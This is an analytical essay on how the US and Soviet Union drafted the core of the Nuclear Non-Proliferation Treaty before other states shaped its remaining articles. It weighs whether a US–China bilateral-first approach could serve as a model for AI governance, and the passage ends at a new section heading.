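# Bilateral-first arms control: how the nuclear nonproliferation norm spread from two powers, and whether AI could follow

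## What "bilateral-first" means

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to help others get the bomb, and every other member promises never to build or acquire one. Nearly every state now belongs. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea has left. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

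The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although they were aiming nuclear missiles at each other, they agreed in private on the core of a rule, then put it to everyone else, including their own allies. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think that if the United States and China settled something between themselves first, other countries might follow. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Whether a wider rule could grow from this agreement depends partly on what the two superpowers contributed in the 1960s and partly on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

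### Norms, treaties and regimes

Political scientists would call the rule against spreading nuclear weapons a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Identity matters here because the NPT sets one standard for states that already had the bomb and another for states that did not.

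A treaty binds only the governments that join it, but a norm can exist without a treaty or reach states that refused to sign one. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the excuses governments make. The United States kept explaining why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, and it would have had no reason to explain if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. The same test works for nuclear weapons. India rejected the NPT, yet it presented its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as a "peaceful" explosion. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified US documents, describes this as a cover. Iran's government is openly weighing withdrawing from the NPT but still denies that it wants a weapon, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* None of this proves that the norm held anyone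 back. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately measure a norm's existence separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because otherwise every country without a bomb would count as proof that the norm works.

A regime is the larger arrangement around a norm. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, defines it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in some area. The nuclear regime includes the NPT and its inspections, controls on nuclear exports, and the shared belief that more nuclear states would make the world more dangerous. Krasner places regimes between basic causes, such as the distribution of power, and what states do. Scholars disagree about how much regimes themselves affect what states do, and this disagreement runs through the history of the NPT. The regime may have restrained states,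 or the superpowers may have restrained them and used the regime to do it.

Nonproliferation also differs from disarmament, arms limitation and confidence-building. Nonproliferation limits the number of states with nuclear weapons. Disarmament eliminates existing weapons, as South Africa did when it gave up its small arsenal. Arms limitation caps the number of weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, lower the risk of misunderstanding without reducing or capping arsenals.

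AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* groups arms control agreements, the nonproliferation regime and hotlines as things two rivals achieved while competing hard, and recommends a similar balance for AI. The grouping is fair, but these achievements differ in how much they require of other countries. Brazil gave up nothing when Washington and Moscow installed a hotline, but joining the NPT would have meant giving up an option its government wanted to keep, and it stayed out for decades. The success of hotlines is therefore poor evidence that two powers can make rules for everyone else. The US–China incident channel, as agreed so far, is like a hotline in this respect.

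### The nuclear background

Five states had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in October 1964. US intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 more had incentives to follow, according to the National Security Archive.

The worry came from the overlap between civilian and military technology. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can produce both. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A state that wants it for weapons must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

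The line between the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology is somewhat less sharp than the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) suggests. The Bulletin calls it a hard line and argues that neither enrichment to bomb grade nor reprocessing has any peaceful purpose. But France has reprocessed fuel from power stations for decades, and Iran has enriched uranium to 60%, which is well above what power stations normally need but below weapons grade. Still, a country can run ordinary reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel itself, and the Bulletin notes that the United States has sought nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries to encourage this.

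The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It grew out of a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to make weapons, and it began work in 1957. Its inspectors compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they find on site. NPT members without nuclear weapons have to accept these checks, which are called safeguards. The agency has no force of its own to stop a violator. The system also leaves a lawful route to a bomb. As the NPT neared approval at the UN, a State Department analyst warned that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" within the rules, withdraw, and build a bomb soon afterwards. A withdrawing state has to give only three months' notice.

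### Four orders of negotiation

An international rule can start in several ways, and the terms below describe who settles its core, and when.

- Bilateral-first: two leading powers settle the core before they ask other states to accept it.
- Club-first: a small group of like-minded states sets the rule and then admits others. Seven industrial democracies did this in 1987 with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared limits on missile exports.
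- Broad-first: states negotiate the rule from the start in a forum open to most or all of them.
- Unilateral example: one state restrains itself and hopes that others will copy it. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned states from possessing them.

The "core" here means the central prohibition and who it applies to. Two powers have not settled the core if they have agreed only that talks would be a good idea, or on where to hold them.

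The NPT is hard to classify. It was formally negotiated in an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, which makes it look closer to broad-first. But the American and Soviet co-chairmen worked out a draft in private and put identical texts before the committee in August 1967. If the test is the order in which people settled the text, rather than where they presented it, then the ban on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons was bilateral-first. Other parts of the treaty were not, because the joint draft left the article on safeguards blank and had no article on disarmament, which Mexico was the first government to suggest. The two powers could settle the ban between themselves but still had to bargain with other countries over the terms for accepting it.

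The two powers took the idea of a nonproliferation treaty largely from smaller states. Ireland proposed a UN resolution in favour of one in 1959, eight years before the joint draft, and the General Assembly had endorsed the idea by November 1965. The label "bilateral-first" still fits the negotiations, because there was no text that both superpowers would sign until they agreed on one. But they deserve less credit for the norm than they usually get, since governments that had backed the Irish resolution did not need Washington and Moscow to teach them that proliferation was bad.

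### Stimson's memorandum and the Baruch Plan

American officials argued from the start over whom to negotiate with first. Five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, proposed that the United States offer to stop improving and making atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It might also lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three would ever use one in war without the consent of the other two. Stimson thought that Moscow would respond better to a direct American offer than to a "general international scheme", and that it would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small nations. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last. This is nearly pure bilateral-first reasoning, except that it includes Britain as a partner.

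Stimson had support inside the government. After the cabinet discussed the matter on 21 September, Patterson told President Truman he was "in thorough agreement" (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*).

Truman's administration took the question to the United Nations instead. In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that there should be a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the UN created it on 24 January 1946 in its first resolution, according to EBSCO's reference article. The three powers had agreed on a forum but not on any part of the rule, so this counts as a broad-first attempt, though a modest one because the commission had twelve members.

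The American proposal started from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, a new international authority would own and control all uranium and thorium mining, oversee research and production plants, inspect for secret weapons work, and license peaceful uses (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). The report left out enforcement to avoid signaling mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, added it. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, as quoted in the US Department of Energy's history, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the system was in place.

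Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union by proposing the reverse order, with the weapons banned and destroyed before the controls were built. Washington feared the Soviets would go on building in secret without inspection, and Moscow thought Washington wanted to keep its monopoly. At the end of the year the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan then failed because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council.

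Broad-first negotiation failed in 1946 and bilateral-first negotiation succeeded in 1968, but the terms of the two deals probably explain more of that contrast than the order of negotiation does. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon it was about to get and the United States, eventually, to surrender the only ones in existence. Under the NPT neither superpower had to give up a single warhead. Oppenheimer leaned towards blaming the order, and complained that his government had relied on UN forums when it should have dealt with Moscow directly, at the highest level. But a private American offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

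### Three claims

People who cite the NPT as a model for AI tend to treat several different claims as one, and the evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next.

The sequence claim is that the United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the nonproliferation rule before other states had a say. The claim would be in serious doubt if drafts and diplomatic cables showed that the wording of the central prohibition came from the wider committee, or from allies whom each superpower was consulting separately. Allied influence is a real possibility, since President Lyndon Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty", and West German officials did press Washington hard over what the treaty would permit.

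The cause claim is that the superpowers' agreement made the norm spread. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) give a strong version of it in the *Journal of Politics*, arguing that widespread nonproliferation is possible only if the superpowers collude to coerce some of the holdouts, and that they can do this only if most states comply willingly in return for benefits. They support this with the history of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. In a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, Elisabeth Roehrlich praised the way they tested a theory against historical evidence. Policy writers often assume the claim is true. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, for example, starts from the premise that superpower cooperation underpinned the regime.

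The cause claim would be weaker if most states had decided against the bomb for their own reasons before anyone pressed them. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues something like this, putting more weight on leaders' political survival at home than on international constraints. The claim would also be weaker if states joined at much the same rate whether or not a superpower had leverage over them. That would better fit Finnemore and Sikkink's picture, in which a norm spreads widely once a critical mass of states has accepted it. The joint draft and the signatures that followed might also partly share a cause, since China's 1964 test alarmed both the superpowers and many smaller states.

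The prescription claim is that AI should follow the same order. Laiq's *Want AI Regulation? Sign a US-China AI Deal First* makes this claim in its title and compares the present AI race to a nuclear build-up without rules. China-US Focus' *The Imperative of a US-China Accord on AI* (2023) had earlier used the NPT to argue for a bilateral agreement. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. The prescription would be weakened by evidence that a club or a broad forum could get further, or that a US–China text would put other governments off. Evidence that AI lacks the conditions that made the nuclear rule workable would also weaken it, and the Bulletin article argues that one of these is missing because AI has nothing like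 the division between civil and military nuclear programmes.

Someone could accept the sequence and cause claims but reject the prescription, on the grounds that AI lacks the conditions of 1968, when there were two dominant powers and a scarce material to count. Someone else could think the nuclear history irrelevant and still want the United States and China to go first, because the most dangerous AI systems are likely to be built there. That argument would depend on evidence about AI, so flaws in the nuclear analogy would not refute it.

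## How the two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

### Before the two powers agreed

Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in October 1958, more than three years before the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on a treaty. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, withdrew his first proposal after many governments abstained on it, then submitted a new version in each of the next three years. Nonproliferation had earlier been only one clause in a broader Western disarmament package of August 1957.

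American officials had little enthusiasm for treating the problem separately. They worried that an agreement might interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements or that the Soviet Union might evade it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an internal history kept secret for decades. The United States somewhat reluctantly supported Ireland's 1959 resolution but, like most of its allies, declined to support the 1960 one. Four allies, Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, voted for the 1960 resolution, as did the Soviet Union.

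In its 1961 resolution, the Assembly unanimously called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to transfer control of them, or the information needed to make them, to states without them. Those other states would promise not to make nuclear weapons or otherwise acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT contain nearly the same promises, so the Assembly had endorsed the basic prohibition five years before the superpowers agreed on a text.

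The vote was unanimous, but the two superpowers disagreed about what "control" meant. Washington thought it could keep American warheads on allied territory, and even create a shared NATO nuclear force, as long as nobody else gained control of the weapons. Moscow thought any such force would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

While that disagreement lasted, non-nuclear states kept working on the terms. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which eight nonaligned states had sponsored and for which both superpowers voted. It set five principles for a treaty:

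- It should have no loopholes through which any state could spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.
- It should strike an acceptable balance between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states.
- It should be a step towards disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
- It should contain workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should not affect the right of states to set up regional nuclear-free zones.

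Latin American governments then went ahead with a zone of their own, signing the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from the region. The superpowers did not produce a joint draft of the NPT until six months later, and they eventually borrowed from the Latin American text to break a deadlock over inspections.

### The Geneva committee and the rival drafts

The formal negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which Washington and Moscow had agreed between themselves to set up in 1961. Five of its members belonged to NATO and five to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The other eight were nonaligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France left its seat empty because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise. West Germany, the country the superpowers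 argued about most, was not a member. It sent observers and often relied on Italy to make its case.

The American and Soviet delegates were the committee's permanent co-chairmen. According to Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, the two delegations worked out recommendations together and then took them to the committee, which decided by consensus (*Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, 1999). Other members could propose anything, but once a joint draft existed, a proposal entered it only if both co-chairmen accepted it.

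At first the two powers had no joint draft, mainly because of the multilateral force (MLF), an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. In December 1964 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow would regard the force in any form as a "hostile act". Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already warned his colleagues that the plan was a major obstacle to a treaty, but they gave it priority anyway. Some were not even sure that they opposed all proliferation. In November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test, Rusk suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own nuclear weapons.

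The United States put a draft treaty before the committee on 17 August 1965. It barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the national control of a non-nuclear state, helping such a state to make them, or increasing the number of states or other bodies with independent power to use them. The draft would still have allowed Britain or France to merge its arsenal into a European force that decided by majority vote, because the number of independent nuclear decision-makers would have stayed the same. West Germany could then have had a vote on using nuclear weapons without any existing nuclear power holding a veto. Britain publicly objected to this, and the Soviet delegate accused the Americans of "legalizing" the MLF.

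The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It would have barred non-nuclear states from taking part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, and nuclear states from handing weapons to their allies' troops, even under alliance command. Taken literally, these terms threatened existing NATO arrangements. Neither draft required inspections or had an article on disarmament. The Americans had wanted compulsory inspections but settled for a promise to "cooperate" after their allies objected that non-nuclear states would find inspections discriminatory. The Soviet draft did not mention inspections.

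Some of the eight nonaligned members considered writing a treaty themselves. In July 1966 American diplomats learned that an Indian draft was circulating among the eight. It would have stopped the production of nuclear material for weapons, obliged the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals, and put every country's nuclear plants, including those of the nuclear powers, under safeguards. The State Department told its embassies to discourage the idea, arguing that a third draft would be particularly unfortunate while Washington was looking for a compromise with Moscow. The effort faded, though it isn't clear that American lobbying was the reason, since the Mexican and Brazilian delegates had already said that the eight would never agree on a draft. The superpowers got to write the text partly because nobody else produced a competing one.

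### How they settled Articles I and II

The breakthrough came in a private discussion in July 1966, when Fisher showed the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a short formula that banned transfers to non-nuclear states and omitted the disputed language about groups of states. The discussion was to be personal and would not commit either government. Roshchin called the formula a step in the right direction but would not accept the omission. Fisher concluded that a deal was possible if the United States agreed to ban transfers through alliances.

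William Foster, Fisher's superior, took this to Rusk at the end of August. Foster thought a treaty could meet the Soviet demand and still let NATO consult about nuclear planning and keep its existing arrangements. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, recommended settling with the Russians first and persuading the European allies afterwards. His recommendation is perhaps the most explicit case in the record for a bilateral-first order.

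Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 and 24 September and agreed on the outline of a treaty that would bar the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to a group of states but would not restrict alliance consultations. A small working group, with Timerbaev among the Soviet members, then met in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel. Its first draft expressly prohibited transfers to states acting together as members of an alliance. Johnson rejected it at Camp David in early October because he did not want to tell his allies that their concerns didn't matter.

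The group tried several other versions before it found wording that both governments could accept, under which nuclear states would not transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". George Bunn, a lawyer on the American team, credited the phrase to the State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker. It gave Moscow the ban it wanted because it covered a NATO fleet, and it spared Washington from humiliating West Germany in the treaty text because it didn't mention NATO. Gromyko recommended accepting the broad wording on 12 October, and by early December both delegations were recommending Articles I and II to their governments. According to Timerbaev, the two articles went into the final treaty unchanged.

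Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not help non-nuclear states make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or acquire such devices, or to seek or receive help in making them. But Article II doesn't expressly stop one non-nuclear state from helping another build a bomb. Timerbaev blames a lack of foresight by the drafters, presumably including himself. The problem was easier to foresee than he suggests, since Norway had already supplied Israel with heavy water, a material useful for producing plutonium.

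The two powers also left important words undefined. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, asked at what point in developing a bomb "manufacture" began. She argued that banning only the final assembly would be too little, but that a ban on every preliminary study would be unworkable. The original Soviet draft had prohibited preparations as well as manufacture, but the final article left preparations out. Both powers accepted a Swiss statement that enriching uranium and separating plutonium for civilian purposes would remain legal. Foster later told the US Senate that building a prototype would break the treaty, as would making parts that had no use except in a nuclear explosive. Other activities would be judged by their purpose.

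West Germany and the other allies did influence what Article I would permit. Washington told them that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, so they could still own missiles and aircraft, take part in nuclear planning, and host American warheads under American control. A future European federation could also inherit the British or French arsenal. The Americans gave Moscow these interpretations in April 1967. Roshchin answered that the Soviet Union would not be bound by them, but Moscow didn't contest them when Rusk repeated them to the Senate in 1968. It had reason not to object, since it wanted to keep the option of stationing Soviet weapons in Warsaw Pact countries.

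Timerbaev thinks the Americans conceded more, and credits the persistence of Soviet diplomats. The American documents make the concession look smaller. Meeker advised Rusk in September 1966 that Fisher's formula did not rule out any nuclear-sharing plan the government was still considering, because Washington had already given up on joint ownership of warheads. The Soviet Union also made concessions. In 1963 it had demanded a ban on even "incidental access" to nuclear weapons, and in December 1965 Gromyko was still attacking NATO's planned nuclear committee and the system under which both Washington and the host country had to approve a launch. Less than a year later he accepted both. It seems fairer to say that the United States gave up a fleet it no longer expected to build, and the Soviet Union gave up its objections to arrangements it couldn't remove.

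The accounts also give different impressions of how the Soviet Union dealt with its allies. Timerbaev recalls that Moscow had no difficulty agreeing on a position with them, apart from some friction with Romania. But according to the U.S. Department of State history, Gromyko told Rusk on 22 September that the Soviet Union had not discussed the private talks with its allies, and insisted on complete discretion. The allies may have raised few objections because they didn't know about the talks.

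### Inspections and the fight over Euratom

The two powers could not settle Article III between themselves in the same way. The problem was Euratom, the nuclear organisation of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. It had its own inspectors, and its members did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants. They said they feared industrial espionage, and the French objected in particular that an IAEA inspector might come from Russia.

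By the end of 1966 both superpowers accepted that non-nuclear states should have to undergo inspections. The Americans wanted wording that would let Euratom inspect its own members. The Soviet delegation called this self-inspection, and its objection had support well beyond its own bloc. Japan objected to special treatment for the Europeans. The UAR wanted uniform IAEA safeguards in all non-nuclear countries, and Sweden wanted a single system for everyone. Rusk himself said that he trusted Euratom's inspectors but did not know how to persuade 120 other countries to trust them, when other regions might then ask to inspect themselves too.

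In March 1967 Washington proposed a transitional arrangement. The IAEA would check the effectiveness of Euratom's system, and IAEA safeguards would take over after three years if the two organisations failed to agree on a method. The West German government rejected this, although its new foreign minister, Willy Brandt, had found it acceptable. West Germany and Italy also resisted sending Articles I and II to the Geneva committee while Article III remained unresolved. This is hard to reconcile with Timerbaev's statement that NATO ministers had accepted the first two articles in December 1966. Perhaps the two governments had accepted the wording but wanted to hold the articles back as leverage.

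The negotiators found a solution that spring in informal conversations, some of them on a mountain railway above Montreux. Timerbaev's colleague M. V. Antyasov had noticed that the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed its members to make either bilateral or multilateral agreements with the IAEA. Timerbaev suggested giving non-nuclear states the same choice. Each would have to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, either individually or together with other states. The Euratom countries could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, with the IAEA checking the inspectors' work. The treaty itself did not have to specify exactly how the two sets of inspectors would divide the work.

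Both delegations tried to get the text through their own bureaucracies by attributing it to the other side, so Washington received a "Roshchin plan" and Moscow a "Foster plan". This nearly backfired when the US ambassador in Moscow discussed the text with Gromyko and they found that each thought the other's side had written it.

Euratom's members kept bargaining after that. In November 1967, after consulting its allies, the United States submitted a version that applied safeguards to nuclear material and no longer to the reactors themselves. The Soviet delegation protested, then accepted it, reasoning that inspectors would have to follow the material into the reactors anyway. West Germany also had the preamble endorse the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", which would mean fewer inspectors walking around its plants. In December, Johnson had to write to Kurt Georg Kiesinger,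 the West German chancellor, to press for agreement.

The resulting article obliges non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also forbids members to supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply to the material involved. It does not cover reactor fuel for warships, because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not naval reactors.

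The treaty exempts the nuclear powers from inspections. India, Brazil, Sweden and others wanted them to accept inspections too, while West Germany and Japan complained that being inspected when the nuclear powers were not would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson tried to answer these objections in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer three days later. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time and had no such agreement in force until 1985.

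### What the other states added

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen gave the committee identical but separate texts because, according to Timerbaev, Moscow was not yet politically ready to put its name to a still incomplete "Soviet-American" treaty. The same day, Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, promised that the draft would be open to consideration by all governments and to negotiation in the committee. That promise held for only some of the articles.

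| Article | What it deals with | In the August 1967 draft | What changed by June 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No transfer of weapons, no help in making them | Complete | Nothing |
| II | No receiving, making or acquiring weapons | Complete | Nothing |
| III | Safeguards | Blank | Full text, after bargaining with Euratom members |
| IV | Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to use it | A duty to share equipment, materials and information |
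| V | Peaceful nuclear explosions | Preamble only | A separate article |
| VI | Disarmament | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate |
| VII | Regional nuclear-free zones | Preamble only | A separate article |
| VIII | Amendments and reviews | Nuclear-state veto, one review conference | Veto kept, further conferences possible |
| IX | Joining, entry into force, who counts as a nuclear-weapon state | Cut-off date of 1 January 1967 | Cut-off date kept |
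| X | Withdrawal and duration | Unlimited duration | A decision on extension after 25 years |

Article XI only covers formalities such as the official languages.

Mexico influenced the new articles more than any other government outside the superpowers. It wanted Article IV to create a legal duty to help developing countries with nuclear energy, as compensation for what they were giving up. The co-chairmen accepted part of this in January 1968, and the General Assembly expanded the article further that spring. The final version gives every member the right to civilian nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help others develop nuclear energy must do so, with particular regard for poorer regions. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the ransom for the non-nuclear states' signatures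 was getting out of hand.

Article V covers peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea people took more seriously then than now. American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and make underground reservoirs, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to develop such explosives themselves. Fisher told the committee in August 1966 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful device from a bomb. He offered instead to have nuclear states carry out explosions for others while keeping custody of the device. The superpowers refused to exempt peaceful devices from the ban and put their offer in the preamble, but Mexico turned it into a binding article. It requires nuclear states to make any benefits available cheaply and without discrimination. No government ever officially asked for the service, so the non-nuclear states gained very little from the article.

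The UAR had asked for an article on nuclear disarmament in March 1966, and in September 1967 Mexico supplied the first draft of what became Article VI. Mexico's text listed what the nuclear powers should negotiate about, including the destruction of all their stocks. The superpowers kept the commitment to negotiate but removed the list. Sweden then persuaded them to specify *nuclear* disarmament and to add that the arms race should end "at an early date". Romania proposed a five-year limit, which the Soviet Union rejected. In May 1968 a Soviet diplomat did ask whether the Americans would accept stronger wording on eliminating arsenals, but he dropped the idea when they refused. Article VI therefore commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and lists no measures.

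Mexico also proposed what became Article VII, which preserves the right of states to create regional nuclear-free zones. Officials in Washington thought it unnecessary, since nothing in the treaty would have prevented such zones. The superpowers first put the provision in the preamble, then made it an article in January 1968, probably because it required no concession from them.

The amendment rules in Article VIII protect the superpowers' settlement from later majorities. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the IAEA's board. The nuclear-state veto goes back to the Soviet draft of 1965. Romania limited the rule slightly, so that an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

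Several countries shaped the provision for review conferences. The first American draft included one because Washington knew that many governments wanted a way to check on progress towards disarmament. Moscow worried that such meetings might weaken the treaty's basic obligations, and in December 1967 it instructed its delegation to oppose holding them every five years. Sweden came up with the compromise of holding one conference after five years and letting a majority of members call for more at five-year intervals. Britain added that the conferences should also examine whether members were living up to the preamble, which contains most of the treaty's language on disarmament.

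The superpowers retreated further on duration. Both wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy, West Germany and Switzerland wanted a fixed term, arguing that nobody could foresee where nuclear technology or disarmament would be in a few decades. Under Article X, members would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Timerbaev's account is inconsistent here, at least in English translation. He describes the clause as an uneasy compromise between nuclear and non-nuclear governments, but also claims that the Italian proposals had no influence on the co-chairmen. The first version is easier to believe because it explains why the superpowers gave up the permanence they had insisted on. Article X also contains the right to withdraw, which the superpowers carried over from their 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

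Many non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to guarantee them protection against nuclear attack, but it did not. Foster had suggested in 1965 that the nuclear parties might promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear ones, except when a nuclear power was involved in the aggression. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any such limit. The co-chairmen eventually offered a Security Council resolution instead.

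### From Geneva to entry into force

The co-chairmen presented a complete draft on 18 January 1968 and a revised draft, which included most of Sweden's changes, on 11 March. They also managed how the committee would report to the General Assembly. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968), which the American side passed to Moscow, treats the two superpower drafts of 1965 as the treaty's starting points. The draft report says that delegations disagreed about parts of the text, then provides for the co-chairmen to send it to New York in the committee's name.

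Moscow pressed for the Assembly to meet in April, fearing that a delay until the autumn would give non-nuclear states time to organise against the treaty. Washington hesitated because it wasn't sure of a majority. Delegates in New York still obtained changes to the preamble and to Articles IV and V. On 12 June 1968 the Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and Brazil, France and India were among the abstainers.

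The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 1 July, along with more than sixty other states. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign that day. To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by the three sponsors and forty other states. Mexico had asked for sixty, but the co-chairmen kept the number low to avoid delay. The treaty met the requirement on 5 March 1970.

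### Which parts were bilateral-first

The claim that the two superpowers agreed first and other states followed holds for Articles I and II, though more narrowly than its supporters usually mean. The United States and the Soviet Union decided what the Irish prohibition would cover, above all whether a NATO force would count as proliferation, and they chose the wording in private before the committee or most of their allies saw it. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state and the veto over amendments also came from them.

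The superpowers agreed on the principle of compulsory inspections in Article III, but the Euratom countries held up the text for a year and changed it. After the central ban was settled, non-nuclear states obtained the final form of Articles IV to VII, recurring reviews and the 25-year term by asking for them, often repeatedly. Timerbaev concludes that the two powers set the terms of the treaty's main provisions, including Articles III and VI. He is right about Article VI insofar as they kept every specific commitment out of it. But they hadn't wanted an article on disarmament, and they wrote one because the other governments kept pressing for it.

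Even so, the superpowers' agreement was probably indispensable, because the delay between 1961 and 1966 came mostly from a dispute over NATO that only the United States and the Soviet Union could end.

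## Why other states accepted the two powers' rule

No government had to sign the treaty drafted in Geneva, and those that signed had different reasons. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours and had few nuclear ambitions, so they ratified quickly. South Korea ratified in April 1975, a month after a resolution in the US Congress called for delaying loans for a South Korean reactor.

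Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to everyone else, and explains states' different responses by what each stood to lose. States that lost little by signing accepted the standard terms. Others signed only after a superpower offered them something extra or threatened them. The most reluctant wanted more than the nuclear powers were willing to give, so they stayed outside and faced penalties. The nuclear powers used one treaty with some side deals because offering every country what the most reluctant one wanted would have required very large concessions, and negotiating a separate contract with each would have taken too long.

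Verdier models this with two rival neighbours, where *z* is the intensity of their rivalry, *c* is the cost of building nuclear weapons, and *z* is larger than *c*. If only one of them arms, it gains *z* − *c* and the other loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*, and if neither does, both get zero. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. A state will then accept the treaty only if the inducement for joining, *a*, plus the penalty for staying out, *d*, is at least *z* − *c*. The inducement and penalty together must therefore be larger where the local rivalry is fierce, and can be smaller where bombs are expensive to build. A larger penalty can also make up for a smaller inducement.

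Verdier found that whether a state joined the NPT was statistically related to how much it would give up by complying and to the rewards and threats it received. But he assumes the nuclear powers act as a single player, so his model doesn't address whether two of them had to agree first.

### Assurance about the neighbours

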